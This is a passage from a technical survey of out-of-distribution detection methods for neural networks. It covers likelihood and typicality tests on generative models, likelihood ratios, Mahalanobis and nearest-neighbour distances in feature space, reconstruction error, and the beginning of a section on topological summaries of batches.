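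Likelihood also performs poorly at detecting outliers among genetic sequences. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an autoregressive model on DNA from known bacteria and tested it on DNA from bacterial classes discovered later. Likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C, which unrelated bacteria can share.

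### Density and typicality in high dimensions

High density and high probability can come apart, and in high dimensions they do so dramatically. Suppose the ID data come from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. The log density is

log p(x) = −919 − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. For an ID input, ‖x‖² is a sum of 1,000 squared standard normal values, so it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. The log density therefore averages −1,419, with a standard deviation of about 22.

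Outliers from a normal distribution with the same mean but half the standard deviation have an average ‖x‖² of 250, which gives an average log density of −1,044. This is 375 nats higher than the ID average, or almost 17 ID standard deviations. A detector that flags low density would accept practically all these outliers and have an AUROC close to 0.

The density here is exact, so there is no estimation error. It is highest at the origin, but the region around the origin has so little volume that ID inputs almost never fall there. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin. This shell is an example of a typical set, the set of inputs whose log density is close to its average.

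A typicality test therefore flags log densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. In Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, the test statistic for a batch of M inputs is

| (1/M) Σ_m (−log p(x_m)) − H |

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a test on single inputs accepts 95% of ID data if it allows a deviation of about 44 nats. The outliers with half the standard deviation are 375 nats off and are easily caught.

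But the typicality test accepts the point (31.6, 0, ..., 0), because its squared distance from the origin is about 1,000 and its log density is therefore almost exactly the ID average. Its first coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean, while fewer than one ID input in a thousand has any coordinate beyond 5. The test misses this because it measures only the distance from the origin, not how that distance is spread across the coordinates.

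Tests based on other notions of typicality miss other outliers. Li and colleagues point out that the average of an input's coordinates also concentrates, around 0, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer distance from the origin as the test. The origin itself has a typical average. The point (1, 1, ..., 1) is at a typical distance, but its average of 1 is more than 31 standard deviations too high. The point (31.6, 0, ..., 0) passes both tests, since its average is only about one standard deviation from 0. A test for unusually large coordinates would catch it but would miss (1, 1, ..., 1).

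The typicality test works best on batches, because averaging over more inputs reduces the spread of the statistic. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But most detectors have to work on one input at a time, and outside experiments, the inputs in a batch rarely all come from the same distribution.

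Typicality tests and density tests both use the likelihood, so neither can separate two groups whose likelihoods have the same distribution, even with large batches. With PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, the typicality test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts. With Glow trained on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of the CelebA faces, and the batch statistic was smaller for CIFAR-10.

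### The effect of changing coordinates

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to describe an input. If y = g(x) for a smooth one-to-one function g, then in one dimension

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |g′(x)|

Let x have a standard normal distribution, and let y be the share of that distribution below x. Then y is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that interval. Converting x to y loses no information, but it changes the densities. An outlier at x = 6 has a very low density when described by x and the same density as every ID input when described by y. Neither the density test nor the typicality test can therefore distinguish outliers from ID inputs when the inputs are described by y.

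The effect can be large for images. Suppose we rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and store their squares. This adds −log(2x) to the log density for each pixel value x. A dark image whose values are all 0.1 gains 1.61 nats per value, while a bright image whose values are all 0.9 loses 0.59. Over 3,072 values, the dark image gains about 6,750 nats relative to the bright one, roughly three times the log-density gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

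Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that a change of coordinates cannot raise an outlier's density above that of the ID data if its true density is zero, since it will remain zero. This is correct but offers little protection in practice, because a flow with a normal distribution for p_Z gives every image some positive density, and a change of coordinates can reverse the order of positive densities.

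Still, coordinates cannot fully explain the reversal, because the PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues used also gave house numbers higher probabilities than photographs. This model assigns probabilities, rather than densities, to whole-number pixel values, so relabelling those values one-to-one leaves the probability of an image unchanged.

### Is the data distribution or the fitted model at fault?

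The 1,000-dimensional example suggests one explanation for the reversal. House numbers might lie in a region where the true CIFAR-10 distribution has high density but very little total probability, like the region around the origin in that example. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers even though it gives them a high likelihood. On this view, the model's density estimates may be accurate, and the mistake is to flag only inputs with low density.

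Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the fitted model is wrong. We would not expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many samples we took, so the true density of house numbers under that distribution should be zero. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. But if the two distributions did overlap, no detector could separate them perfectly, and that seems implausible for house numbers and photographs of animals and vehicles.

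They also question whether the typical set should define what is normal. If each entry in a long sequence is 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, typical sequences contain about 75% ones. The sequence of all ones is not typical, but it is more probable than any particular typical sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with it would give a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability.

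If the model is wrong, it remains to explain why it generates good images. Zhang and colleagues show that the error can be tiny. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible ID images, all equally probable, and 100 possible outliers with a true probability of zero. A fitted model moves 0.01% of the total probability from the ID images to the outliers:

- Each outlier now has a probability of 0.0001/100 = 10⁻⁶.
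- Each ID image has a probability of 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly lower.

The model assigns every outlier a higher density than any ID image, but it generates an outlier only once in 10,000 samples. Its average log-likelihood on ID data is 0.0001 nats below the best possible value, so the error would barely affect the usual measures of quality.

The same reasoning allows for a gap as large as the one between SVHN and CIFAR-10. Halving the width of a region along each of 3,072 dimensions reduces its volume by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about 2,100 nats. A model that wrongly assigns a little probability to outliers can therefore give them a very high density if they occupy a small enough region. Smooth images such as house numbers probably occupy less volume than textured photographs, although this is hard to measure.

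Both explanations thus predict that the model will rarely generate house numbers, so its samples can't be used to tell which is correct. The success of typicality tests isn't evidence for either one, because a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch outliers with such values even if the model is wrong to assign them.

### What flows learn from images

Better evidence comes from looking inside the models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied flows built from coupling layers. Such a layer splits an image into two parts and leaves one part, x_a, unchanged. It uses x_a to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the other part, x_b:

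x_b → (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

The volume term is the sum of the values of s, so training favours large scales. But large scales push z far from zero, where p_Z is low, unless x_b + t is small. The layer can only combine large scales with z near zero if −t is a good prediction of x_b. In effect, the likelihood is high when the layer can predict one part of the image from the other.

Many flows divide an image's pixels into two sets that alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so a layer can predict each pixel from its neighbours. This works for almost any image with smooth patches. A RealNVP flow trained only on clothing could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as well. Images with large areas of a single colour are especially easy to predict, which fits the high likelihood of house numbers and constant images.

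Splitting images into top and bottom halves instead, so that neighbouring pixels were no longer available, led to another shortcut. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the top. This shortcut also worked on digits the flow had not been trained on.

Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by adding a narrow bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t. The likelihood of handwritten digits then fell below that of clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed the same. A similar change improved the ranking of CelebA faces against SVHN house numbers, but the house numbers still had slightly higher likelihoods.

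Maximum-likelihood training does not prevent a generative model from assigning high density to outliers. Given any bounded density and a finite training set, Kirichenko and colleagues show how to construct another density with the same values on the training data and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of outliers. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which one a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure. Flows can learn to give a particular outlier dataset a low likelihood if training penalises high values on it. Zhang and colleagues found that this also worked for a version of PixelCNN, without lowering the likelihood of in-distribution data.

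These results favour model error as the explanation for the reversal on images. If the true distribution gave house numbers a high density, we would not expect a narrower bottleneck or a penalty on outliers to reverse the ranking without making the model worse on ID data. The 1,000-dimensional example is still valid, but it concerns outliers that could have come from the ID distribution, and house numbers probably couldn't have come from CIFAR-10.

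One remedy is to fit the flow to features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. With CelebA or SVHN as the ID data, AUROC was close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as outliers, it was only 0.73, but SVHN no longer had the higher average likelihood. The features had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so the lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, a density estimate on features can't detect outliers that differ from the ID data only in ways the features don't capture.

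### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues try to remove the influence of general properties such as smooth backgrounds or the proportion of G and C. They train a second model of the same design on corrupted ID data, in which they have randomly replaced some of the pixel values or DNA bases. The corruption destroys the patterns specific to the ID classes but keeps much of the general statistics, so they call this the background model. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

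LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose an ID image has a log-likelihood of −6,000 under the main model and −6,200 under the background model, while an image of a house number has −4,100 and −4,050. The house number has the higher likelihood under the main model, but the log-likelihood ratio is +200 for the ID image and −50 for the house number, so the ratio ranks them correctly.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an outlier rises with the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). If the outlier distribution is known, no other score detects more outliers at any given false-alarm rate. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

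In practice the outlier distribution is unknown, and the background model is only a substitute for it. The method assumes that an input splits into independent background and meaningful parts and that both models describe the background equally well. It also depends on the corruption rate, which Ren and colleagues chose using outliers from a different dataset than the one in the final test, though they report that simulated outliers can be used instead.

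In the original experiments, the likelihood ratio clearly outperformed plain likelihood on images and achieved the best results of the methods compared on DNA. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) repeated the method on images and reported slightly worse AUROC than the original, possibly because its models were simpler. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ratio helps because both models make the same error on outliers, so the error cancels.

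Features that both models describe equally well also cancel, even if they would have revealed an outlier. In the running example, let the background model be a single Gaussian fitted to the pooled data, with a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Its vertical distribution is the same as that of the true density, so the vertical coordinate drops out of the ratio. R = (3, 4) and S = (3, 0) therefore both score 0.91, close to the highest possible score of 0.96. The ratio still detects P and Q, but it misses R, which plain density detected.

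### Better models of the data can be worse detectors

Li and colleagues argue that density is the wrong quantity for detecting outliers even when a model estimates it perfectly, so reducing estimation error would not be enough to prevent the failures.

Their simplest example has ID data from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers from N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), with μ as its only parameter. Setting μ = 0 reproduces the ID distribution exactly, but ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so an ID input at −2 gets the same score as an outlier at 2. The AUROC is 0.855. As μ moves towards −∞, the model fits the ID data increasingly badly, but its ranking approaches one in which smaller x always counts as more normal. This is the best possible ranking for these outliers, with an AUROC of 0.921.

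The example shows that a higher likelihood on ID data need not mean better detection. Shifting μ is not a usable method, however, because the right direction depends on the outliers. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, moving μ towards −∞ would reduce AUROC to 0.079.

Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with images. They treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that its density was known exactly, and briefly trained a second Glow model on samples from it. The second model fit those samples worse than the true density did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it was better at detecting CelebA faces as outliers, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. A less accurate model can outperform the true density only when the outliers have some density under the ID distribution, which Zhang and colleagues consider implausible for most real pairs of datasets.

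Li and colleagues also tested models fitted to real data. In one experiment, they modelled a ResNet-50's ImageNet features as a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, which is the density model behind Mahalanobis distance. They then gradually replaced the covariance estimated from the data with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The mixture fitted the ID data worse and worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

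In another experiment, RealNVP flows of different sizes were trained on CelebA and tested with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. The flows that gave new faces the lowest likelihood detected outliers poorly, but among those with higher likelihoods, AUROC eventually fell as likelihood rose. The shortcuts that flows learn may be part of the problem, since a larger flow can also get better at predicting pixels in images of any kind.

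Diffusion models generate much better images than these flows, so they help test whether the problem is limited to older models. Li and colleagues scored images by their diffusion loss under the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet. This score detected plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. It had apparently learned to denoise repeating patterns in general, much as flows learn to predict neighbouring pixels.

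This result is less direct than those for flows, because the diffusion loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood. A different score from the same model might do better, but a score based on reconstruction error would probably also do poorly on textures, because the reconstructions are accurate.

A perfect model could also have trouble because a density reflects every detail of the data, including details that have nothing to do with the outliers of interest. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the images show dogs and all breeds of each animal are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. A model that captures breeds accurately would then assign any dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any cat. Modeling only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other animals,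 but the right level of detail depends on which outliers the detector should catch.

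## Distances in feature space

Distance scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They can use information that the logits drop, and they describe the data much more simply than a flow does, for example with one ellipsoid per class or the training points themselves. How well they work depends on whether that description fits the training features and whether the network gives outliers different features.

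### Three versions of Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance between an input's features z and a mean μ is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary in each direction. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared offsets along each axis, each divided by the variance along that axis.

There are three common ways to choose the mean and covariance:

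- A pooled Gaussian uses the mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ of all the training features together. It assumes that the ID data form a single ellipsoidal cloud.
- Class means with a shared (or "tied") covariance give one distance per class, and the score uses the smallest, min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c). The detector subtracts each training input's class mean before estimating Σ, so the spread between classes doesn't count. This assumes one cloud per class, all with the same shape and orientation.
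- Class-wise covariance replaces Σ with a separate Σ_c for each class. The clouds can then have different shapes, but each must still be an ellipsoid.

In the running example, the pooled variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, while the shared covariance is 1 in every direction. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the threshold on D² must be about 5.0 for the pooled Gaussian and about 6.0 for the nearest class.

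| Point | D², pooled Gaussian | D², nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| P (12, 0) | 14.4, flag | 81, flag |
| Q (0, 0) | 0, accept | 9, flag |
| R (3, 4) | 16.9, flag | 16, flag |
| S (3, 0) | 0.9, accept | 0, accept |

Q lies at the pooled mean, so the pooled Gaussian scores it as the most normal input possible, even though few training inputs fall nearby. The nearest-class distance catches P, Q and R and misses only S, as exact density did.

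The nearest-class distance catches Q only because the classes are well separated. If we move the centres to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the origin is at a squared distance of 1 from both, well within the normal range. A density detector misses it too, since the ID density is now higher at the origin than at either class centre. Softmax confidence there is still 0.5, the lowest possible value, so a confidence detector flags it. But it also rejects every ID input in a narrow strip around the decision boundary, where ID inputs are now common.

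A shared covariance causes errors when classes differ in spread. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9 along some direction, so the shared variance is 5. An outlier 4 units from the mean of the narrow class has a D² of 16 under that class's own variance but only 3.2 under the shared one. An unremarkable member of the wide class, 6 units from its mean, has a D² of 7.2 under the shared variance, so it looks more abnormal than the outlier.

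Detectors usually share one covariance matrix across classes anyway because there are typically too few examples per class to estimate separate ones, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. The covariance matrix for ResNet-50's 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. A matrix estimated from so few images shows no variation in more than 700 directions, so it has no inverse.

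### Why features might be Gaussian

The version with class means and a shared covariance comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their justification starts from the log density of a Gaussian class:

log p(z|c) = −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + constant

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare classes. The remaining terms are linear in z, like the logits of an ordinary classifier. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to the same kind of softmax classifier that networks already have. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained features might be Gaussian.

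The cancelled term is the one missing from the energy score in the running example. Mahalanobis distance includes that term, which is why it detects P and R.

However, a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian features. If we multiply every class's density by the same function of z (and rescale), the classifier stays the same, but the features need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues supported the Gaussian assumption by finding that assigning each test image to its nearest class mean under this distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This shows that the class means are well placed, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the class distributions.

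Their detector also shifted each image's pixels slightly to reduce the distance, much as ODIN shifts them to raise confidence. It measured distances at several layers of the network and combined them with learned weights. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN house numbers as outliers, the true negative rates were as follows.

| Score | TNR |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
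| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 54.5% |
| With pixel shifts | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% |
| With both | 96.4% |

The distance on its own did better than softmax confidence but much worse than ODIN. Using several layers probably helped because early layers keep information that later ones discard. For Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (photographs of scenes), distances at early layers often separated outliers better than those at the final layer. These datasets may also differ from CIFAR-10 in image style, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from detecting new classes.

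### Feature norms and plain-coloured images

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested both parts of the assumption on large image classifiers. If a class is Gaussian in many dimensions, the norms (lengths) of its feature vectors should be close to one value. But in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the norms varied widely within and between classes. The features also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the spread of individual classes differed considerably from the shared covariance.

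Because of these departures, inputs with small feature norms received small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or not. The detector therefore systematically accepted outliers with small norms, including black and other single-colour images, which produce little activity in the network. Flows trained on pixels also assigned high likelihoods to single-colour images, but for a different reason.

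A feature vector near the origin can look normal even when it is far from every ID input. Suppose the features have 1,000 dimensions and the origin is 20 standard deviations from a class mean. The squared distance of an ID input from its own class mean averages 1,000, as in the earlier density example. A feature vector of zero has a squared distance of only 20² = 400, so it looks far more normal than any real member of the class. A test that also flagged unusually small distances would catch it, like the typicality test for densities.

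Müller and Hein instead divide each feature vector by its norm, φ → φ/‖φ‖, and estimate the means and covariance from the normalised vectors. Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of outliers, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. They also ran 17 simple synthetic tests, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. For the three models they highlight, the original distance failed 5, 10 and 14 tests, while the normalised version failed none.

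Normalisation did not help three of the 44 models. Two of these were vision transformers trained with a carefully chosen combination of data augmentation and regularisation, and their norms already behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts. This supports the explanation that irregular norms cause much of the trouble in the other models.

But dividing by the norm also discards information. In the running example, P = (12, 0) and S = (3, 0) both become (1, 0), so the normalised distance can't detect P, the most extreme outlier. The experiments suggest that on image benchmarks, outliers like P are less of a problem than outliers with small norms.

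### Nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid assuming any particular shape by comparing an input with individual training inputs. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, normalise all the feature vectors and use the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A large r_k indicates an outlier. This score needs no class labels and works for curved or irregular clouds. It mainly assumes that outliers lie in sparser regions than ID inputs. It also weights all directions equally, so a step in a direction where the data hardly vary counts no more than a step of the same length in a direction where they vary widely.

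Neighbour distance is a form of density estimate. If N training inputs have local density p(z), a small ball of volume V around z contains about N·p(z)·V of them. So the ball that contains k inputs is larger where the density is lower. With enough training data and no normalisation, the score gives about the same results as exact density in the running example, catching P, Q and R but not S.

With normalisation, the detector compares only directions. R points 53° away from its nearest class, further than about 98% of ID inputs, so the detector still catches it. P has the same direction as S, so it passes. Q is at the origin and has no direction. Outliers clustered around Q would point in all directions, so the detector would catch some and miss others.

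Sun and colleagues report that the features of each class failed a statistical test of normality. With thousands of inputs per class, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, so detection performance is more informative. They computed both scores from the same CIFAR-10 network, with k = 50, and found the following FPR95 values.

| Outliers | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
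|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest neighbours had the better average, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five datasets. Both scores improved when the network was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls inputs of the same class together in feature space. Average FPR95 was then 11.1% for nearest neighbours and 16.5% for a Mahalanobis detector.

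Müller and Hein found the opposite ranking in their larger comparison. Averaged over their 44 ImageNet models, FPR95 was 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 42.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the normalised version. Since nearest neighbours and the normalised version both ignore feature norms, the gap between them probably comes from the covariance, which gives more weight to directions in which ID inputs vary little.

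Whether this weighting helps depends on the network and the outliers. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance to the class means when the ID data were CIFAR-10 and the outliers came from Tiny ImageNet. But the ResNet-50 experiment by Li and colleagues in the previous section favored Euclidean distance. They replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance.

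### Reconstruction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. To use it for detection, we can fit it separately to each class, keep the first few directions and measure how much of an input's offset they leave out:

E_c(z) = ‖(z − μ_c) − V_c V_cᵀ(z − μ_c)‖²

The columns of V_c are the directions kept for class c, so the second term is the part of the offset that they can reconstruct. The score is the smallest error over all classes. It relies on each class lying near its own flat subspace and on outliers lying away from all of these subspaces.

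The earlier example of a class with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1 shows how reconstruction error differs from Mahalanobis distance. An outlier 20 units from the mean along the wide axis and one 0.4 units away along the narrow axis both have a D² of 16. If PCA keeps only the wide axis, their reconstruction errors are 0 and 0.16, compared with an average of 0.01 for ID inputs. Reconstruction error therefore detects only the second outlier, even though the first is much farther from the mean.

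The reconstruction error therefore misses outliers that are far from their nearest class along a high-variance direction (type 4 in the classification by Kaur and colleagues). Their detector keeps the top 40% of components and combines the reconstruction error with a Mahalanobis distance, which still responds to such outliers. When they used the reconstruction error alone, its performance depended heavily on the network. It did much worse than the other scores with DenseNet features, but better than any other single score when the ID data were SVHN and the network was a ResNet-34.

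A detector can also measure Mahalanobis distance along only some directions in feature space, as Kamoi and Kobayashi did in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020). The designer then has to choose which directions to keep, ideally without using any outliers.

### When irrelevant directions hide the outliers

Even if the features are perfectly Gaussian, a distance-based detector can miss outliers that differ clearly from ID inputs in one direction but look normal in many others. If outliers differ from ID inputs by five standard deviations along a single direction, a detector that measures only that direction has an AUROC above 0.999. With 999 more independent directions in which outliers have the same distribution as ID inputs, the average squared distance is 1,000 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of about 45, and 1,025 for outliers. The two groups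 then overlap so much that AUROC falls to about 0.65.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a real network. They split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions:

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + ...

Here l_d is the input's offset along direction d, and λ_d is the variance in that direction. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the outliers had clearly larger distances along the 120 directions with the highest variance. The two groups had similar distances along the remaining directions, which contributed much of the total distance. AUROC was only 0.750.

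Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the pooled Gaussian:

RMD = min_c D_c² − D₀²

If all the classes have the same mean along a direction, their shared variance in that direction equals the pooled variance, so the two distances cancel there. AUROC rose to 0.811. In a simulation where the outliers differed from the in-distribution data along only one direction, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1.000.

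The method assumes that outliers differ from ID data along the same directions that separate the known classes. In the running example, the scores are 66.6 for P, 9 for Q and −0.9 for both R and S. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 2.8, so relative Mahalanobis distance misses R, which both ordinary versions caught. Up to a constant and a change of scale, it is the log-likelihood ratio between the nearest class and the pooled Gaussian, so it misses the same kind of outlier as the likelihood ratio in the previous section.

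The benefit of the relative distance also depends on training. Ren and colleagues tested BERT, a language model, on requests to a software assistant, with unsupported kinds of requests as the outliers. Before BERT was fine-tuned on the task, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance reached 0.979, slightly above the relative one. They suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the irrelevant features.

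More training does not always have this effect. As a network learned to classify bacterial DNA, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy and then levelled off, ending at 0.690.

### Choosing directions without seeing outliers

If irrelevant directions are the problem, we could remove them, but only if we knew which ones they were. To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues gave a Mahalanobis detector information that no real detector would have. They took features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, applied PCA to the ID inputs and outliers together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the best AUROC.

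This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The figure is somewhat inflated, because they used the outliers both to find the components and to choose how many to keep. The selection also failed to transfer to other outlier datasets. For a small vision transformer, keeping the 32 components that were best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made the same detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

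Methods that select directions from ID data alone gained much less. When Li and colleagues used vision transformers to detect ImageNet-OOD, relative Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as the ordinary distance or worse. So did ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the features outside a principal subspace.

Some recent methods also look outside the main directions of the ID data. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that ID features vary mostly within a principal subspace, while outliers spread into the directions at right angles to it. Their method, P-OCS, randomly rotates and rescales the part of the features outside the subspace, leaves the rest alone and measures how far the feature vector moves:

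s(z) = ‖(A − I) r‖

In this formula for a single step, r is the part of the feature vector outside the principal subspace, A is the random transformation, and I is the identity. The score is therefore a randomly weighted reconstruction error. If r is zero, the score is zero, however far away the input is within the subspace. In the running example, the first principal component of the pooled data is horizontal, so r is the vertical coordinate. P-OCS can detect R but misses P, Q and S.

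Ren and colleagues found outliers that stood out along the directions of highest variance and looked normal along the others, which conflicts with the central claim of P-OCS. The two analyses used different covariance matrices, so their subspaces don't match exactly, but P-OCS would probably still detect such outliers poorly.

The reported results are also hard to accept as they stand. On a set of skin images, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% after one perturbation step, and an AUROC of 99.77% with an FPR95 of 42.04% before any perturbation. The last two figures cannot both be right, because if 42% of outliers pass at the threshold where 95% of ID inputs do, AUROC can be at most 97.9%. Their formula also gives every input a score of zero before any perturbation, so it's unclear what they measured there. They report that P-OCS did best on ImageNet, but they compared it with only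 three other detectors.

*CORE*, the 2026 score by Yang and colleagues, also uses a residual, but one defined by the predicted class's weight vector, so it doesn't depend on which directions have high variance. In the running example, the residual is again the vertical coordinate, so it can help with R but not with S.

### When outliers share the features of a known class

Choosing better directions cannot help if the network gives outliers the same features as ID inputs. Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance for this reason when Li and colleagues tested a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks on dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its three known classes, so it wasn't poorly trained. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs almost entirely covered the region of the cats.

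A two-dimensional plot could miss a difference in other directions. For a stronger test on larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and outlier features, then tested it on new examples. They call it an oracle because a real detector would have no labelled outliers. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the more difficult outliers from ImageNet. For the vision transformers, using the outliers to select components brought Mahalanobis distance close to the oracle's performance, so most of the remaining error also occurred with the oracle.

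Li and colleagues go slightly too far in treating the oracle's error as irreducible for any feature-based method, because a nonlinear score can sometimes separate groups that a linear one cannot. For example, any linear score places Q above half the ID inputs and below the other half, giving an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class detects it. The oracle's error is better understood as an estimate of how much the features overlap, and it is probably a reasonable one when there are many feature dimensions and plenty of labelled outliers.

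### Larger models and more training data

A network trained on more varied data is more likely to learn features that distinguish unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, from ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD, measured as 1 minus AUROC, decreased slowly with scale and was still more than 5% for the largest model.

The best of six standard detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, remained well below the oracle at every scale. Using outliers to select the right components closed much of the gap. Larger networks therefore learn many features that could reveal outliers, but detectors still don't pick out the useful ones.

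Some of the apparent benefit of scale may come from exposure to the outlier classes during pretraining. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers often use to pretrain networks before fine-tuning them on ImageNet's thousand classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images by softmax confidence, although their accuracy on ImageNet had barely changed.

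This pretraining also improves distance scores. In Müller and Hein's tests, pretraining a ConvNeXtV2-B network on ImageNet-21K reduced the average FPR95 of normalised Mahalanobis distance from 37.5% to 21.0%. If the network learned to recognise some of the outlier classes during pretraining, this gain is weak evidence that it would detect classes absent from its pretraining data.

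## Topological summaries of a batch of inputs

Distance scores compare one input's features with those of the training data. A topological summary describes a batch of feature vectors by how many separate pieces they form and whether they surround any holes. It uses only the distances between members of the batch, so it can detect a change in their arrangement but not a shift of the whole batch.

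Working with batches also changes the task. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes window-level detection, which tests whether a group of inputs differs from a reference set, from sample-level detection, which scores each input separately. A window-level detector can flag a batch without identifying which inputs caused the shift.

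### Components and loops

Persistent homology records how the shape of a set of points changes with scale. In the most common version, the Vietoris–Rips construction, we join any two points whose distance is at most r and let r grow from zero. Two kinds of structure appear and disappear along the way:

- Components (H0) are separate pieces. Every point starts as its own component at r = 0, and whenever two components join, one of them disappears.
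- Loops (H1) are closed chains of edges around an empty space. A triangle counts as filled once all three of its sides are present, and a loop disappears when filled triangles cover it.

The points {0, 1, 2} on a line form three components until the scale r reaches 1, when both neighbouring pairs join and one component remains. Two components disappear at that scale, so the finite H0 lifetimes are {1, 1}. The last component never disappears, and summaries usually leave it out. A batch of n points therefore has n − 1 finite H0 lifetimes.

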